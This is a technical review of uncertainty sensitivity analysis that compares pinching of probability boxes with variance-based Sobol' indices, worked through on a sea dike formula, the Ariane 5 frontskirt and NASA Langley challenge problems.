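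A range found by sampling is therefore an inner estimate, and the true range is at least as wide. If the inner estimates for two inputs overlap, so do the true ranges, and the analyst can report that the ranking is unsettled. A gap between the inner estimates is weaker evidence that the ranking is settled, because sampling may have missed targets that would close the gap. Ferson and Tucker offered no general method for computing ranges guaranteed to include every possible reduction, and listed finding one as future research.

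### Choosing targets to suit an interest

People with a stake in the result can choose targets that favor them. Ferson and Tucker list such gaming among the known pitfalls of pinching when several interests or analysts are involved. For example, a firm that tests fire doors could pinch the fire probability to 0.3 and the door's failure probability to 0.2. Both targets fit the evidence, but the door's failure probability then scores 60% and the fire probability 40%, the reverse of the midpoint result.

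Reporting the full ranges exposes this trick, but a party can also influence the original bounds. If the firm persuaded the analyst to widen the door's interval from [0.2, 0.4] to [0.1, 0.5], the door would score 57% and the fire probability 43%, even if both inputs were pinched to their midpoints. The analyst should therefore ask for evidence supporting each input's bounds before computing any scores.

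## Choosing how to measure the narrowing

The percentage reduction also depends on how the analyst measures uncertainty. Ferson and Tucker conclude that no measure is best for every purpose, because a single number always leaves out part of what a p-box describes.

| Measure | What it responds to | What it misses | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Ignorance about the whole distribution | Natural variation, and which values are in doubt | No single value of the output matters most |
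| Width of the probability interval at one threshold | Ignorance about how often the output passes the threshold | Everything at other values | The harm begins at a known level |
| Upper limit of that interval | The highest probability the evidence allows | The lower limit | The risk must stay below a tolerance limit |
| Width on a logarithmic scale | The ratio between the limits | The absolute size of the risk | The limits are powers of ten apart |
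| Interval of possible variances | How much the output might vary | Ignorance about the average | The output needs to be consistent |
| Maximum entropy | The most spread-out distribution allowed | The difference between ignorance and variation | Overall unpredictability matters, whatever its source |
| Hartley-type measure | How many possibilities remain open | Natural variation | The evidence is a set of alternatives or intervals |

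### The whole range or one threshold

The pump example shows how much the choice can matter. As before, spare parts take one to three hours from the depot and four to eight from the central store, and repairs average between eight and nine hours. Suppose each source has a fixed delivery time that the analyst doesn't know. The analyst could study any of the three unknowns and here pinches each to its midpoint.

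| Calculation | Breadth | Outage over 11 hours | Outage over 18 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 hours | [0.43, 0.92] | [0.00, 0.08] |
| Depot delivery pinched to 2 hours | 25% | 49% | 0% |
| Store delivery pinched to 6 hours | 50% | 16% | 99% |
| Average repair pinched to 8.5 hours | 25% | 29% | 58% |

An outage of more than 18 hours practically never happens with a part from the depot, so studying the depot would reveal nothing about that risk. For outages of more than 11 hours, the depot is the most useful thing to study, because a part from the store usually causes an outage that long anyway and most of the doubt concerns parts from the depot. Breadth, which combines the ignorance at all durations, ranks the depot and the repair time equally. If the plant starts to lose money after 18 hours, the last column is the one to use.

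When the risk must stay below a tolerance limit, the analyst may care only about the upper limit of the risk bound. In the first fire example, pinching the fire probability to its midpoint lowers the upper limit from 0.12 to 0.08, a fall of 33%. Pinching the door's failure probability to its midpoint lowers it to 0.09, a fall of 25%. These scores depend heavily on the targets. Both are 0 if the analyst pinches each input to the top of its range, and they are 67% and 50% if the analyst pinches each to the bottom. Learning that the risk is exactly 0.12 would also score 0, although it would remove all uncertainty about the risk.

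### Why the scores need not total 100%

In the opening section's example, three factors, each in [0, 2], score 50% each. The reason is easier to see with two factors first. The width of a product of two positive intervals is the sum of two terms, each the width of one interval times the midpoint of the other. In the fire example, this is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.10. Pinching an input to its midpoint removes the term that contains its width and leaves the other unchanged, so the scores of 60% and 40% total 100%. The scores total 140% if the analyst instead pinches each input in turn to the bottom of its range, and 60% if the analyst uses the top.

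With three factors, the width has a fourth term, equal to a quarter of the product of all three widths. Pinching any factor to its midpoint removes both the factor's own term and this shared term, so the shared term counts in all three scores. When each factor lies in [0, 2], all four terms equal 2, and pinching one factor to 1 removes two of them, so each factor scores 50%. In the sprinkler example, the shared term is only 0.004 out of 0.058, and the scores total about 114%.

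### Width on a logarithmic scale

For products, there is a measure that avoids both the overlap and the dependence on targets. Suppose the risk is a product of n inputs, and input i lies between positive limits lᵢ and uᵢ. Suppose also that the inputs are independent in the sense that any combination of their values is possible. The lower limit of the risk, L, is then the product of all the lower limits, and the upper limit, U, is the product of all the upper ones. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

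log(U/L) = log(u₁/l₁) + log(u₂/l₂) + … + log(uₙ/lₙ)

The left side is the width of the risk on a logarithmic scale, and each term on the right is the log-width of one input. If the analyst pinches input i to a value t, then t multiplies both limits of the pinched result and cancels out of their ratio. What remains is the sum without the term for i, whatever t was. The score is therefore

percentage reduction for input i = 100 × log(uᵢ/lᵢ) / log(U/L)

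and the scores total 100%. In the example with sprinklers, the upper limit is three times the lower one for the fire probability, twice for the door and five times for the probability that the sprinklers fail. The risk itself spans a factor of 30. The scores are 32% for the fire probability, 20% for the door and 47% for the sprinklers, the same order as before.

On a log scale, however, a fall from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ counts as much as a fall from 0.1 to 0.01. Suppose a risk lies between 10⁻⁶ and 0.1. One study could raise the lower limit to 10⁻⁵, and another could lower the upper limit to 0.01. Each would remove one of the five powers of ten and score 20%. On the ordinary scale, the first study would narrow the range by about 0.01% and the second by 90%, and a regulator worried about frequent accidents would want only the second. The method also fails if the lower limit is zero, as it is for the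 sea dike, because the log-width is infinite. If the harm can happen in several ways and the risk is a sum of products, the scores again depend on the targets.

Reliability engineers also take logarithms of failure probabilities. *A framework for global reliability sensitivity analysis in the presence of multi-uncertainty* (Ehre, Papaioannou and Straub, 2020) fits a surrogate to the logarithm of the failure probability and calculates variance-based scores from the surrogate.

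### Variance, entropy and Hartley-type measures

A p-box usually allows many distributions, so its variance is an interval too. For a quantity known only to lie in [a, b], the variance can be anything from 0 to (b − a)²/4. Analysts can measure the narrowing by the largest possible variance or by the width of the variance interval. When Ferson and Tucker removed the variation from A in the last of their eight studies, the largest possible variance of the sum fell by about 65%, twice the percentage fall in the sum's breadth. An engineer who wants consistent results would find the variance figure more useful. A study of average repair times would change neither variance score, because the spread of repair times is the same whatever their average.

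Entropy measures how unpredictable a quantity is. For a uniform distribution of width w it is log₂ w, and for an imprecise input some researchers use the highest entropy of any distribution the input allows. This maximum is the same for an interval and a uniform distribution over the same range, so replacing the interval with the distribution would score 0 even though the analyst had learned exactly how the quantity varies. The percentage reduction in entropy also depends on the units. Narrowing a uniform distribution from four hours to one reduces entropy by 100% in hours, because log₂ 1 is 0, but by 25% in minutes. *A new moment-independent uncertainty importance measure based on cumulative residual entropy* (2024) uses a version of entropy that can't be negative, calculated from the probabilities of exceeding each value.

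For a single event with probability p, *New Importance Measures Based on Failure Probability in Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) considers both the entropy and the variance, p(1 − p). Both are largest at p = 0.5, even if the analyst knows that probability exactly. They measure how hard the event is to predict, so they are a poor guide to how much we could learn about its probability through research.

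Hartley-type measures count possibilities. If a set of n alternatives contains the truth, the measure is log₂ n, which falls to zero when only one is left. A common version for an interval is log₂(1 + width), averaged by mass if there are several intervals. The rocket structure analysis in the next section uses a measure of this type. The interval version also depends on the units. Narrowing an interval from eight hours to two reduces the measure by 50% in hours but 22% in minutes, while the ordinary width falls by 75% in either unit.

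### Sobol' indices

The main alternative to pinching divides up the variance of the output. The analyst gives every input a precise distribution and calculates how much of the output's variance comes from each. The first-order Sobol' index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', is

Sᵢ = V(E(Y | Xᵢ)) / V(Y)

where Y is the output, Xᵢ is the input, E is an average and V a variance. To find it, the analyst fixes Xᵢ at each possible value, averages the output over the other inputs, and calculates how much those averages vary. The result equals the expected percentage fall in variance from learning the true value of Xᵢ. A total index also counts the input's interactions with others. If the inputs are independent, the first-order indices and all the interactions add up to 100%.

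If both probabilities in the first fire example have uniform distributions over their ranges, the fire probability accounts for 67.5% of the variance, the door for 30%, and their interaction for 2.5%. The analyst doesn't have to choose a pinching target, because the calculation averages over all of them.

We now have to choose distributions instead of targets. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) points out that the user must specify or implicitly assume them before the analysis starts. If we use triangular distributions that peak at 0.3 for the fire probability and 0.2 for the door, the indices are 56% and 43%. With peaks at 0.1 and 0.4 instead, they are 79% and 20%. The evidence in the example consists only of limits, so it doesn't favor any of these choices. A follow-up, *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018), tests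 how stable the indices are by perturbing the distributions of the individual inputs.

### Lower and upper indices

Hall handles this problem by calculating an index for every distribution in the allowed set and reporting the lowest and highest. The conference version, in *Sensitivity Analysis of Model Output* (2005), applies the method to a mass on a damped spring under a repeated force. The index ranges from 0.00 to 0.07 for the mass, from 0.18 to 0.76 for the spring's stiffness, and from 0.19 to 0.70 for the frequency of the force. The mass matters least, but the other two intervals overlap too much to show which of those inputs matters more. Stiffness and frequency can't both reach their upper values under the same distribution, because first-order indices total at most 1.

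The fourth input, the damping, has no index because Hall knew only that it lay in [5, 10]. Without a distribution, it had no variance to divide up. Pinching could have scored it like any other input. The search also took a lot of computation, with 50,000 simulated draws for each of 30,000 sampled combinations of the unknown parameters.

Schöbi and Sudret define imprecise Sobol' indices in the same way for parametric p-boxes and calculate them from a single surrogate. They check the method on a product of two normally distributed inputs, with means in [−1, 1] and standard deviations in [0.5, 1]. Each input has a first-order index between 0 and 0.8 and a total index between 0.2 and 1. An input's first-order index is 0 when the other input has a mean of 0, because the average product is then 0 whatever value the first input takes.

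Schöbi and Sudret's second example is a mass on two springs that receives a short push. The index is between 0.31 and 0.46 for the strength of the push, between 0.22 and 0.41 for its duration, and between 0.22 and 0.31 for the displacement at which the second spring yields. The other three inputs have indices below 0.04. Fifty runs of the model were enough for good estimates. When they pinched the p-boxes to their central distributions, the ordinary indices fell inside these intervals, as they should. For a truss bridge with seven uncertain loads, they needed 100 runs. The loads with the highest indices also had the widest intervals.

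In this approach, the size of an index reflects the importance of natural variation, and the width of its interval reflects the analyst's ignorance. The indices therefore measure something different from pinching. In the sum of A and B from the previous section, A's index lies between 0 and 0.25 and B's between 0.75 and 1, because B varies much more. Yet research on either one would remove about the same breadth, so an analyst who used the indices to plan research would favor B without good reason.

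More recently, Zhong, Tan and Fu (2026) mapped how the indices change with the unknown parameters in *Analytical Extraction of Conditional Aleatory Sensitivities Across Epistemic Space*. They test the method on a formula with two varying inputs whose ranges are uncertain. The first input has an index of about 0.95 when its range is at its widest and the second's is at its narrowest. At the opposite extreme, the second input dominates. Lower and upper indices would show only that each input might matter a lot or very little, while the map shows which unknown ranges determine this. For a model of groundwater flow, they needed 5,000 runs, compared with 45 million for nested sampling.

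### A jet engine analyzed both ways

Sobol' indices can also rank the unknowns directly, if the analyst assigns a probability distribution to each and averages out natural variation first. *Mixed aleatory-epistemic uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis* (Kamariotis, Antinori, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2019) compares this Bayesian approach with pinching on a model of the air that cools and seals the inside of a jet engine. Of the model's 63 uncertain inputs, 12 were pressures and temperatures that vary in operation, and 51 were dimensions known only within manufacturing tolerances. The output was the sum of three air flows, as a percentage of the main gas flow.

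For the interval analysis, they sampled dimensions within the tolerances, simulated the operating conditions for each sample, and recorded the lowest and highest average flow. With 100 samples, the range was 1.19% to 1.61%. For the Bayesian analysis, they gave each dimension a uniform distribution over the same tolerance. The 95% credible interval, which contains the average flow with 95% probability under those assumptions, was 1.19% to 1.60%. Both analyses drew dimensions evenly from the same ranges, so the close match isn't independent confirmation. The interval analysis's range may also be too narrow, since 100 samples of 51 dimensions would miss most extreme combinations.

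Kamariotis and colleagues then pinched one dimension to its midpoint. They chose the effective area of an opening, which they already expected to matter. The spread of the output curves shrank considerably, but they compared the plots by eye and didn't calculate a percentage. The Bayesian analysis produced indices for many dimensions and showed no sign of interactions. The ranking was the same for the flow's average and its variance, though they mention a standard test function for which the two rankings differ completely.

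They conclude that pinching scores "lack a clear interpretation" and miss interactions unless the analyst pinches several inputs together. They are right about interactions. Their criticism about interpretation is fair for plots compared by eye, but a percentage reduction has a definite meaning. It is how much narrower the bound would be if the input turned out to equal the target. A Sobol' index has a clearer meaning for planning research only if the distributions are credible. Pinching a single dimension also can't show whether the two methods would rank the 51 dimensions differently.

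### The case for variance and the reply

Supporters of variance-based methods value them because the sensitivity indices describe the expected effect of research without requiring a guess about what it will find. In *Sensitivity Analysis of Model Output*, Tarantola and colleagues apply the method to a score of how ready European countries are for online business. Some data were missing, and experts disagreed about how to weight the score's components. For Germany, finding the true value of one missing figure would reduce the variance of the score by 38% on average, while the choice of weights accounted for 56%. They add that the weights have no true value, since they reflect different aims. A high sensitivity index therefore doesn't guarantee that research could reduce the uncertainty.

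Dividing variance into shares also led Terry Andres to the stronger claim that at most ten inputs can be influential, if an influential input is one that contributes at least 10% of the uncertainty. He compared inputs to members of the Canadian House of Commons, few of whom can have much influence. Ferson and Tucker call this reasoning the "anova myth", after the statistical method analysis of variance. The reasoning holds for shares of a fixed total, but most measures of uncertainty don't divide that way, as the factors in [0, 2] show. Their counterexample is the United States Senate, where any of the hundred members can hold up a bill unless three-fifths vote to end the debate. They agree that a few inputs usually dominate in practice, but not that this must always be so.

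They also object that risk analysts usually care about rare, extreme outcomes, and the variance of the output can be a poor guide to those. *Efficient variance-based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2024) supports this, reporting that the classical approach works for failure probabilities when the model is almost linear and the inputs are almost normal, but can misjudge which inputs matter in strongly nonlinear problems. The objection is weaker against methods like that of Ehre and colleagues, which analyze the failure probability itself. According to *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023), dependence between inputs is also a problem, because the indices then no longer divide up the variance or have a unique interpretation.

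Even among methods that assume precise distributions, the choice of measure can change the ranking. *Sensitivity analysis for sets* (2023) compared four indices on maps of pollutant concentration. One index ranked the first of two inputs far above the second, and another reversed the order. An analyst could therefore compute several measures and report only the one that favors a preferred study, just as they could with pinching targets. It is safer to choose the measure before seeing any scores, based on the decision the research is meant to inform.

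## Two engineering cases worked through

Ferson and Tucker analyzed a sea dike using a formula short enough to check with a calculator. The formula comes from a reliability study of a dike on the Frisian coast of the Netherlands. Hall and Lawry (2001) adapted it to imprecise inputs in *Imprecise Probabilities of Engineering System Failure*, and Ferson and Tucker used that version with different numbers.

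### The dike and its inputs

A layer of blocks protects the seaward face of the dike from the waves. The margin of safety, in meters, is

Z = ΔD − H tan α / (M cos α √s)

The first term is the strength of the blocks and the second is the stress from the waves. The dike fails if Z is negative.

| Input | Meaning | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | Relative density of the blocks | [1.60, 1.65] |
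| D | Thickness of the blocks | [0.68, 0.72] m |
| α | Angle of the dike's face | tan α in [0.32, 0.34] |
| M | Correction for errors in the formula | [3.0, 5.2] |
| H | Wave height (average of the highest third) | Weibull, scale in [1.2, 1.5] m, shape in [10, 12] |
| s | Wave steepness offshore | Normal, mean in [0.039, 0.041], standard deviation in [0.005, 0.006] |

With every input at a central value, the strength is 1.14 m and the stress 0.55 m, which leaves a comfortable margin of 0.59 m.

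Unlike the other inputs, M cannot be measured directly on the dike. The formula implies that the conditions under which blocks fail, plotted in suitable units, lie on a straight line through the origin with slope M. According to Hall and Lawry, data on such failures are scarce and very expensive to collect, and only ten relevant measurements existed for the site. The interval for M comes from the spread of the experimental measurements.

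### Three answers to the same question

Ferson and Tucker estimated the probability of failure in three ways.

| Method | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Monte Carlo, 10 million draws | 0.0000141 |
| Second-order Monte Carlo, 10,000 rounds | Mean 0.000149, maximum 0.008 |
| Probability bounds | [0, 0.044] |

For the ordinary simulation, Ferson and Tucker replaced each interval with a uniform distribution and set the parameters for wave height and steepness to the midpoints of their ranges. The second-order simulation is the nested sampling described earlier. They write that the upper bound is "over 3,600 times larger" than the first estimate, but their printed figures give a ratio of about 3,100.

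The choice of method could decide whether the dike passes inspection. If the tolerance limit were 0.01, both simulations would put the dike safely below it, but the bound would not establish whether it was below or above.

Ferson and Tucker say that anyone who suspects the bounding method of inflating the risk can check the upper limit by setting every unknown to its least favorable value. But if only M is at its worst value, 3.0, and everything else has its central value, a rough integration gives a failure probability of only about 0.0002. The upper limit of 0.044 is the highest failure probability consistent with the evidence, not a forecast.

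### The pinching results

Ferson and Tucker then pinched each input in turn. As nominal targets, they used the midpoint of each of the four intervals and the precise distributions of H and s from the ordinary simulation. They also searched for the lowest and highest score that any permitted target could give.

| Input pinched | Reduction, nominal target | Range over all targets |
|---|---|---|
| M, formula correction | 53% | 41–60% |
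| H, wave height | 23% | 15–30% |
| D, block thickness | 10% | 9.2–11% |
| α, angle | 6.5% | 3.8–9.1% |
| Δ, block density | 5.5% | 4.7–5.7% |
| s, wave steepness | 3.6% | 2.0–5.2% |

The first three places are the same for any choice of target. M's lowest score is above H's highest, and H's lowest is above D's highest. D stays narrowly ahead of the angle, at 9.2% against 9.1%. The ranges of the last three overlap, so their order is unsettled. For H and s, the search covered only Weibull and normal distributions, so H's place is secure only if wave heights follow a Weibull distribution.

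The nominal scores total about 102%, which is close to 100% because the inputs interact little over such narrow ranges and the model is almost additive there.

### Why the slopes give a different order

Before pinching any inputs, Ferson and Tucker calculated how fast Z changes with each one. Wave steepness has the largest of these six local derivatives and M the smallest, but M has the highest pinching score and steepness the lowest.

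The two rankings differ because a derivative does not reflect how uncertain the input is. Multiplying each slope by the width of the unknown range reconciles them. The slopes, widths and products below are newly calculated from Ferson and Tucker's inputs. The slopes are taken at central values, and the widths for H and s are the breadths of their p-boxes.

| Input | Size of slope | Unknown width | Slope × width | Share of total | Pinching score |
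|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.13 | 2.2 | 0.29 | 51% | 53% |
| H | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 23% | 23% |
| D | 1.6 | 0.04 | 0.065 | 11% | 10% |
| α | 2.0 | 0.018 | 0.036 | 6% | 6.5% |
| Δ | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 6% | 5.5% |
| s | 6.8 | 0.0028 | 0.019 | 3% | 3.6% |

The products give the same order as pinching and nearly the same scores. M could be 27% above or below its midpoint, whereas the blocks' thickness is known to within 3%. The slope for steepness is large mainly because steepness values are so small that a change of one unit would be 25 times the average.

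Slopes also depend on the units. Measuring block thickness in centimeters would divide its slope by 100 and move it from third place to last. The product of slope and width stays the same in any unit.

This shortcut works for the dike because Z is nearly linear over most of the input ranges. It would fail for the formula x(1 − x) + y from an earlier section if we took the slope with respect to x at x = 0.5, where it is zero. Pinching avoids this problem because it recomputes the whole bound.

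Derivatives are still useful for deciding what to change. An engineer can't alter M, which describes the formula's errors, but can order thicker blocks. Ferson and Tucker name the angle and the thickness as the inputs most open to manipulation. Making the blocks 10 cm thicker would add about 0.16 m to the margin and, by the rough integration explained below, cut the upper limit on the failure probability from 0.043 to about 0.003. Research on M might lower that limit further or not at all, depending on the findings.

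### From the margin to the probability of failure

The pinching scores measure the breadth of the p-box for Z, and most of that breadth lies where Z is well above zero and the dike is safe. The part below zero, which matters for judging whether the dike will fail, contributes little to the breadth.

Ferson and Tucker did not publish scores for the failure probability, so the figures in this subsection are a new calculation. Suppose every unknown except the one being pinched takes its least favorable value. For a given steepness s, the dike fails if the waves are higher than

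h(s) = ΔDM cos α √s / tan α

If H has a Weibull distribution with scale λ and shape k, the probability of a wave higher than h(s) is exp(−(h(s)/λ)ᵏ). Averaging this over the normal distribution of s gives the probability of failure. In the worst case, Δ = 1.60, D = 0.68, tan α = 0.34, M = 3.0, λ = 1.5, k = 10, and s has a mean of 0.039 and a standard deviation of 0.006. Integrating numerically in steps of half a standard deviation gives 0.043. Ferson and Tucker's 0.044 is slightly higher, probably because of the slicing and because a p-box also allows curves that belong to no single Weibull or normal distribution.

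| Input pinched to its nominal target | Upper limit on failure | Fall | Breadth score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.043 | – | – |
| M | 0.00006 | 99.9% | 53% |
| H | 0.005 | 89% | 23% |
| α | 0.024 | 44% | 6.5% |
| D | 0.026 | 40% | 10% |
| s | 0.026 | 39% | 3.6% |
| Δ | 0.033 | 24% | 5.5% |

M and H keep the first two places, but the rest of the order changes. Steepness scores about the same as block thickness here, although its breadth score is only a third as large. Failures happen mostly when steepness is unusually low, and pinching s makes such values rarer. This greatly affects the tail of Z but hardly changes its breadth.

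The falls total more than 330%, because the same reduction counts in several inputs' scores, as it did for the product of three factors.

On this measure, every input's rank depends on the values chosen for pinching, because pinching any input to its least favorable value leaves the upper limit at 0.043. The nominal result for M applies if a study finds a value of 4.1. A finding of 3.5 would give an upper limit of about 0.002.

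This last figure also shows that a modest study could help without finding M exactly. Evidence that M is at least 3.5 would cut the upper limit by 95%, even if researchers learned nothing about how high M might be.

### Whether M can be learned

Using intervals for the strength inputs and precise distributions for the waves, Hall and Lawry had earlier found a failure probability between 1 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻³. They reported that the bounds on M dominated the width of this range. Their wave data differ from Ferson and Tucker's, so the two sets of limits aren't directly comparable, but both analyses reach the same conclusion about M.

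They also doubted that one number can describe the formula's errors, because a straight line through the origin was hard to justify when they plotted the ten measurements. If the true relationship is curved, M has no single value, and pinching it to 4.1 assumes knowledge that nobody could obtain. More experiments would still help, but they would have to establish the shape of the curve as well as its slope.

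To see how much the straight-line assumption affects the result, Hall and Lawry dropped M and assumed only that higher waves, relative to the strength of the blocks, make failure more likely and that the other group of inputs has the opposite effect. The failure probability then lay between 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.87. The interval for M therefore covers only part of the uncertainty about the formula. The score of 53% correctly measures how much we would gain if the formula had the right shape and only its slope were in doubt.

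### The Ariane 5 frontskirt

A computer can evaluate the dike formula thousands of times in a moment, but analyzing the frontskirt of the Ariane 5 rocket, a thin reinforced shell, takes far more computation. Engineers want to know how far the loads on it can grow during flight before it buckles. They express this limit as a load proportionality factor, the multiple of the planned loads at which the structure fails. One run of the full finite element model, which divides the shell into small pieces and calculates how they deform, takes about 32 hours on a high-performance computer.

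Oberguggenberger, King and Schmelzer (2007), in *Imprecise probability methods for sensitivity analysis in engineering*, therefore tested the method on a simplified model that takes one hour per run. Its 17 inputs are temperatures, pressures and mechanical loads, and the factor is about 3.54 when all are at their central values.

Even at an hour per run, they could not pinch all 17 inputs, because trying five values for each in every combination would take more than 700 billion runs. A companion paper, Oberguggenberger, King and Schmelzer (2007), in *Reliability of Shell Structures Through Sensitivity Analysis*, explains how they chose which inputs to pinch. They ran the model 100 times with all the inputs varying and calculated how strongly each correlated with the factor after removing the linear influence of the others. Five inputs had correlations clearly different from zero. They kept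 three of these: a large booster load of 3 million newtons on one side of the frontskirt, a smaller one of 1 million newtons on the opposite side, and a thermal load on one of the cylinders.

Five values for each of three inputs make 125 combinations, which take about five days to compute. The researchers interpolated between these results, so freezing an input required no further runs. They let each input vary by up to 15% on either side of its central value and represented it as a triangular fuzzy number, a stack of nested intervals that shrink towards the center. They scored the output with a Hartley-type measure, averaged over the stack.

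They then repeated the analysis with a strong link between the two booster loads.

| Input frozen | Measure, loads unlinked | Reduction | Measure, booster loads linked | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1481 | – | 0.1357 | – |
| Large booster load | 0.0398 | 73% | 0.0287 | 79% |
| Thermal load | 0.1268 | 14% | 0.1011 | 25% |
| Small booster load | 0.1430 | 3% | 0.0329 | 76% |

Without the link, the large booster load dominates. Oberguggenberger and colleagues attribute this to the set-up, in which one load is three times the other. They got the same ranking when they described the inputs by p-boxes based only on means and variances, and again when they used the correlations.

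The 3% score for the small booster load is less reliable. The search for the lowest and highest output in each interval could be off by 0.02 at either end, or about 10–20% of the width of the output range, which is far more than the effect of freezing this load. Some of the error may cancel because all the calculations used the same 125 runs. The correlations, which came from a separate set of runs, suggest that the load has a small effect, so its third place is believable.

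Using 15% for every input also makes the ranking less useful for deciding what to research. M's interval in the dike study came from measurements, but here every input had the same percentage uncertainty, so the large booster load was uncertain by 450,000 newtons and the small one by 150,000. The scores show which load matters most if all are equally well known in percentage terms. If engineers already knew the large load to within 2%, it would score much lower, and a study of the thermal load might be more useful.

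### When one input carries news of another

With the link, the small booster load goes from almost irrelevant to nearly as influential as the large one, even though the structure is unchanged. Oberguggenberger and colleagues represented the link by restricting which pairs of loads could occur together. Without the link, any pair in the two ranges is possible. With a link of 0.98, where 1 is the strongest, the possible pairs form a thin diamond along the diagonal, so the loads are high together or low together.

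Freezing the small load at its center then restricts the large load to a short line across the diamond, about 4% of its original range. Most of the 76% reduction therefore comes from the narrower range of the large load. The two booster scores total 155% because studying either load would also resolve most of the uncertainty about the other.

If the link is real, engineers planning research could measure whichever booster load is easier and learn nearly as much as from measuring both. But the same score could mislead engineers deciding which load to control. Holding the small load steady would help only if whatever kept it steady also acted on the large one. If the two rise and fall together because of a common cause, such as the way the boosters burn, the large load would still vary and the structure would be almost as uncertain as before.

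The link also raised the thermal load's score from 14% to 25%, although the thermal load wasn't part of it. An analyst who had studied each load separately would have had no reason to expect either change, and the 125 runs would have been the same in both cases. Once the grid existed, testing different links took almost no extra computation, whereas the correlation method required another 100 runs for each new link.

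Applying the grid to the full model would take 4,000 hours, or more than five months nonstop, and still cover only three inputs. Oberguggenberger and colleagues concluded that the correlation method gave the best results for the effort, and they planned to make the full analysis feasible by starting it late in the loading sequence. They warned that this shortcut could also give misleading results, because a small change early in the sequence might alter how the structure fails.

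## Tests in which a ranking decided what information to request

The dike and rocket analyses end with a ranking, so they can't show whether new knowledge would have narrowed the bound as predicted. Two challenges set by NASA's Langley Research Center come closer to testing this. Teams received a computer model with unknown parameters, ranked the parameters, and could then ask the organizers for better information about a few of them.

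### The 2014 challenge

Crespo, Kenny and Giesy built the problem in *The NASA Langley Multidisciplinary Uncertainty Quantification Challenge* around a remotely piloted twin-jet test aircraft whose controls may lose effectiveness and whose signals may arrive late. The model has 21 uncertain parameters. Four follow known distributions, four are constants known only to lie between 0 and 1, and 13 follow distributions whose own parameters are known only within limits. Research could therefore reduce the uncertainty in the last 17.

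The aircraft has eight requirements, each with a score that is negative when the aircraft meets it. The teams had to find a range for the probability that the aircraft misses at least one requirement, and another for the average of its worst score. They then ranked the 17 parameters by how much learning more about each might narrow these two ranges, and chose four. The organizers sent each team improved models for only its chosen four.

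The teams had to choose without knowing how the organizers would narrow each parameter. In its answers to questions about the challenge, NASA warned that assuming a parameter's range would narrow to its left half would probably give a different ranking from assuming it would narrow to its right half. It wanted rankings that depended as little as possible on such assumptions. Pinching analysis also requires choosing a target, but here the organizers chose it after the teams had finished their rankings.

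*The NASA Langley UQ Challenge* (Crespo, 2016) summarized the responses of the 11 groups that took part. Two groups (Pedroni and Zio; Patelli and colleagues) fixed one parameter at a time and measured how much the range narrowed, as in pinching. Others used variance-based indices. The rankings varied considerably between groups, and the important parameters for the average score differed from those for the failure probability. Crespo described a "cascading effect", in which the final ranges depended on each group's earlier choices, including how it fitted its parameters to the data, how it ranked them and which four it refined.

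A narrow range could also result from too few simulations. Teams simulated between 100 and 10,000 random conditions for each set of unknown values, and those near the low end could miss rare but severe failures, which made their ranges for the average score too narrow. Crespo also warned that a refinement might not help at all, and advised teams to refine one parameter at a time and repeat the whole analysis after each.

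### Refining in stages

In *Uncertainty Reduction using Bayesian Inference and Sensitivity Analysis*, Sankararaman used variance-based indices to decide which parameters to request information about. Parameter 1 ranked first for both outputs. Parameter 12 ranked second for the failure probability and parameter 21 ranked second for the average score, so an analyst choosing all four parameters at once would probably have included 12 and 21. Sankararaman requested only parameter 1 at first, repeated the analysis, and then requested parameters 5 and 12. The last request was for parameter 2, and parameter 21 was never requested.

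| Parameters refined so far | Average worst score | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | [0.02, 1.11] | [0.09, 0.70] |
| 1 | [0.05, 0.22] | [0.20, 0.60] |
| 1, 5 and 12 | [0.04, 0.15] | [0.28, 0.41] |
| 1, 5, 12 and 2 | [0.04, 0.15] | [0.30, 0.41] |

The early requests worked well. Refining parameter 1 narrowed the two ranges by 84% and 34%. Sankararaman expected parameter 12 to affect mainly the failure probability, and that range shrank by another two-thirds in the next round. The final request, for parameter 2, worked less well. Sankararaman chose it to narrow the range of the average score and expected little effect on the failure probability. The range of the average score didn't change to two decimal places, and the range of the failure probability narrowed slightly.

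These figures are only a rough check on the predictions. The indices for parameter 1 (0.42 for the average score and 0.35 for the failure probability) predict the fall in variance if the parameter's unknowns were settled completely, but the table shows the lowest and highest sampled values after a partial refinement. Sankararaman also used only 500 random conditions for each set of unknowns, so the ranges for the average score may have the flaw that Crespo described.

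### Four unknown constants

The next challenge, which ran in 2019 and 2020, offered a simpler choice. *The NASA Langley Challenge on Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Crespo and Kenny, 2021) sets a problem with four unknown constants, e1 to e4, each between 0 and 2. Five other quantities vary over the same range, and the teams had to work out their distributions from 100 five-second recordings of how one part of the system responds. Finding the constants and distributions that could have produced the recordings is called calibration.

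Each team could make up to four requests, and each request would raise the lower limit or reduce the upper limit of one constant. NASA told the teams that it wanted to identify the constants whose narrower limits would most reduce the spread of the output. It did not tell them how far the limits would move.

### Adaptive pinching

Lye, Kitahara and colleagues (2022), in *Robust optimisation of a dynamic Black-box system under severe uncertainty*, calibrated the model in two ways. One version assumed that the varying quantities follow beta distributions, a flexible family with two shape parameters. The other used staircase distributions, which consist of 50 flat steps and can take almost any shape. Lye and colleagues then ranked the constants with a method they call adaptive pinching:

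1. Compute the p-box of the output at six moments, multiply each area by the time since the previous moment, and add the results to get a volume.
2. Divide the calibrated range of one constant into ten equal parts.
3. Keep only the simulations in which the constant falls in a given part, and recompute the volume. Do this for all ten parts.
4. Record the largest percentage reduction, and repeat the process for the other constants.

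This is partial pinching in which a computer chooses the target. The whole analysis took less than a minute because it reused existing simulations, whereas each calibration took five to eight hours.

The scores are optimistic because each comes from the most favorable tenth of the range. The true value could lie in any of the ten parts, and there was no guarantee that a constant's range could be narrowed by 90%. Ferson and Tucker's remedy would have been to report the lowest reduction as well as the highest.

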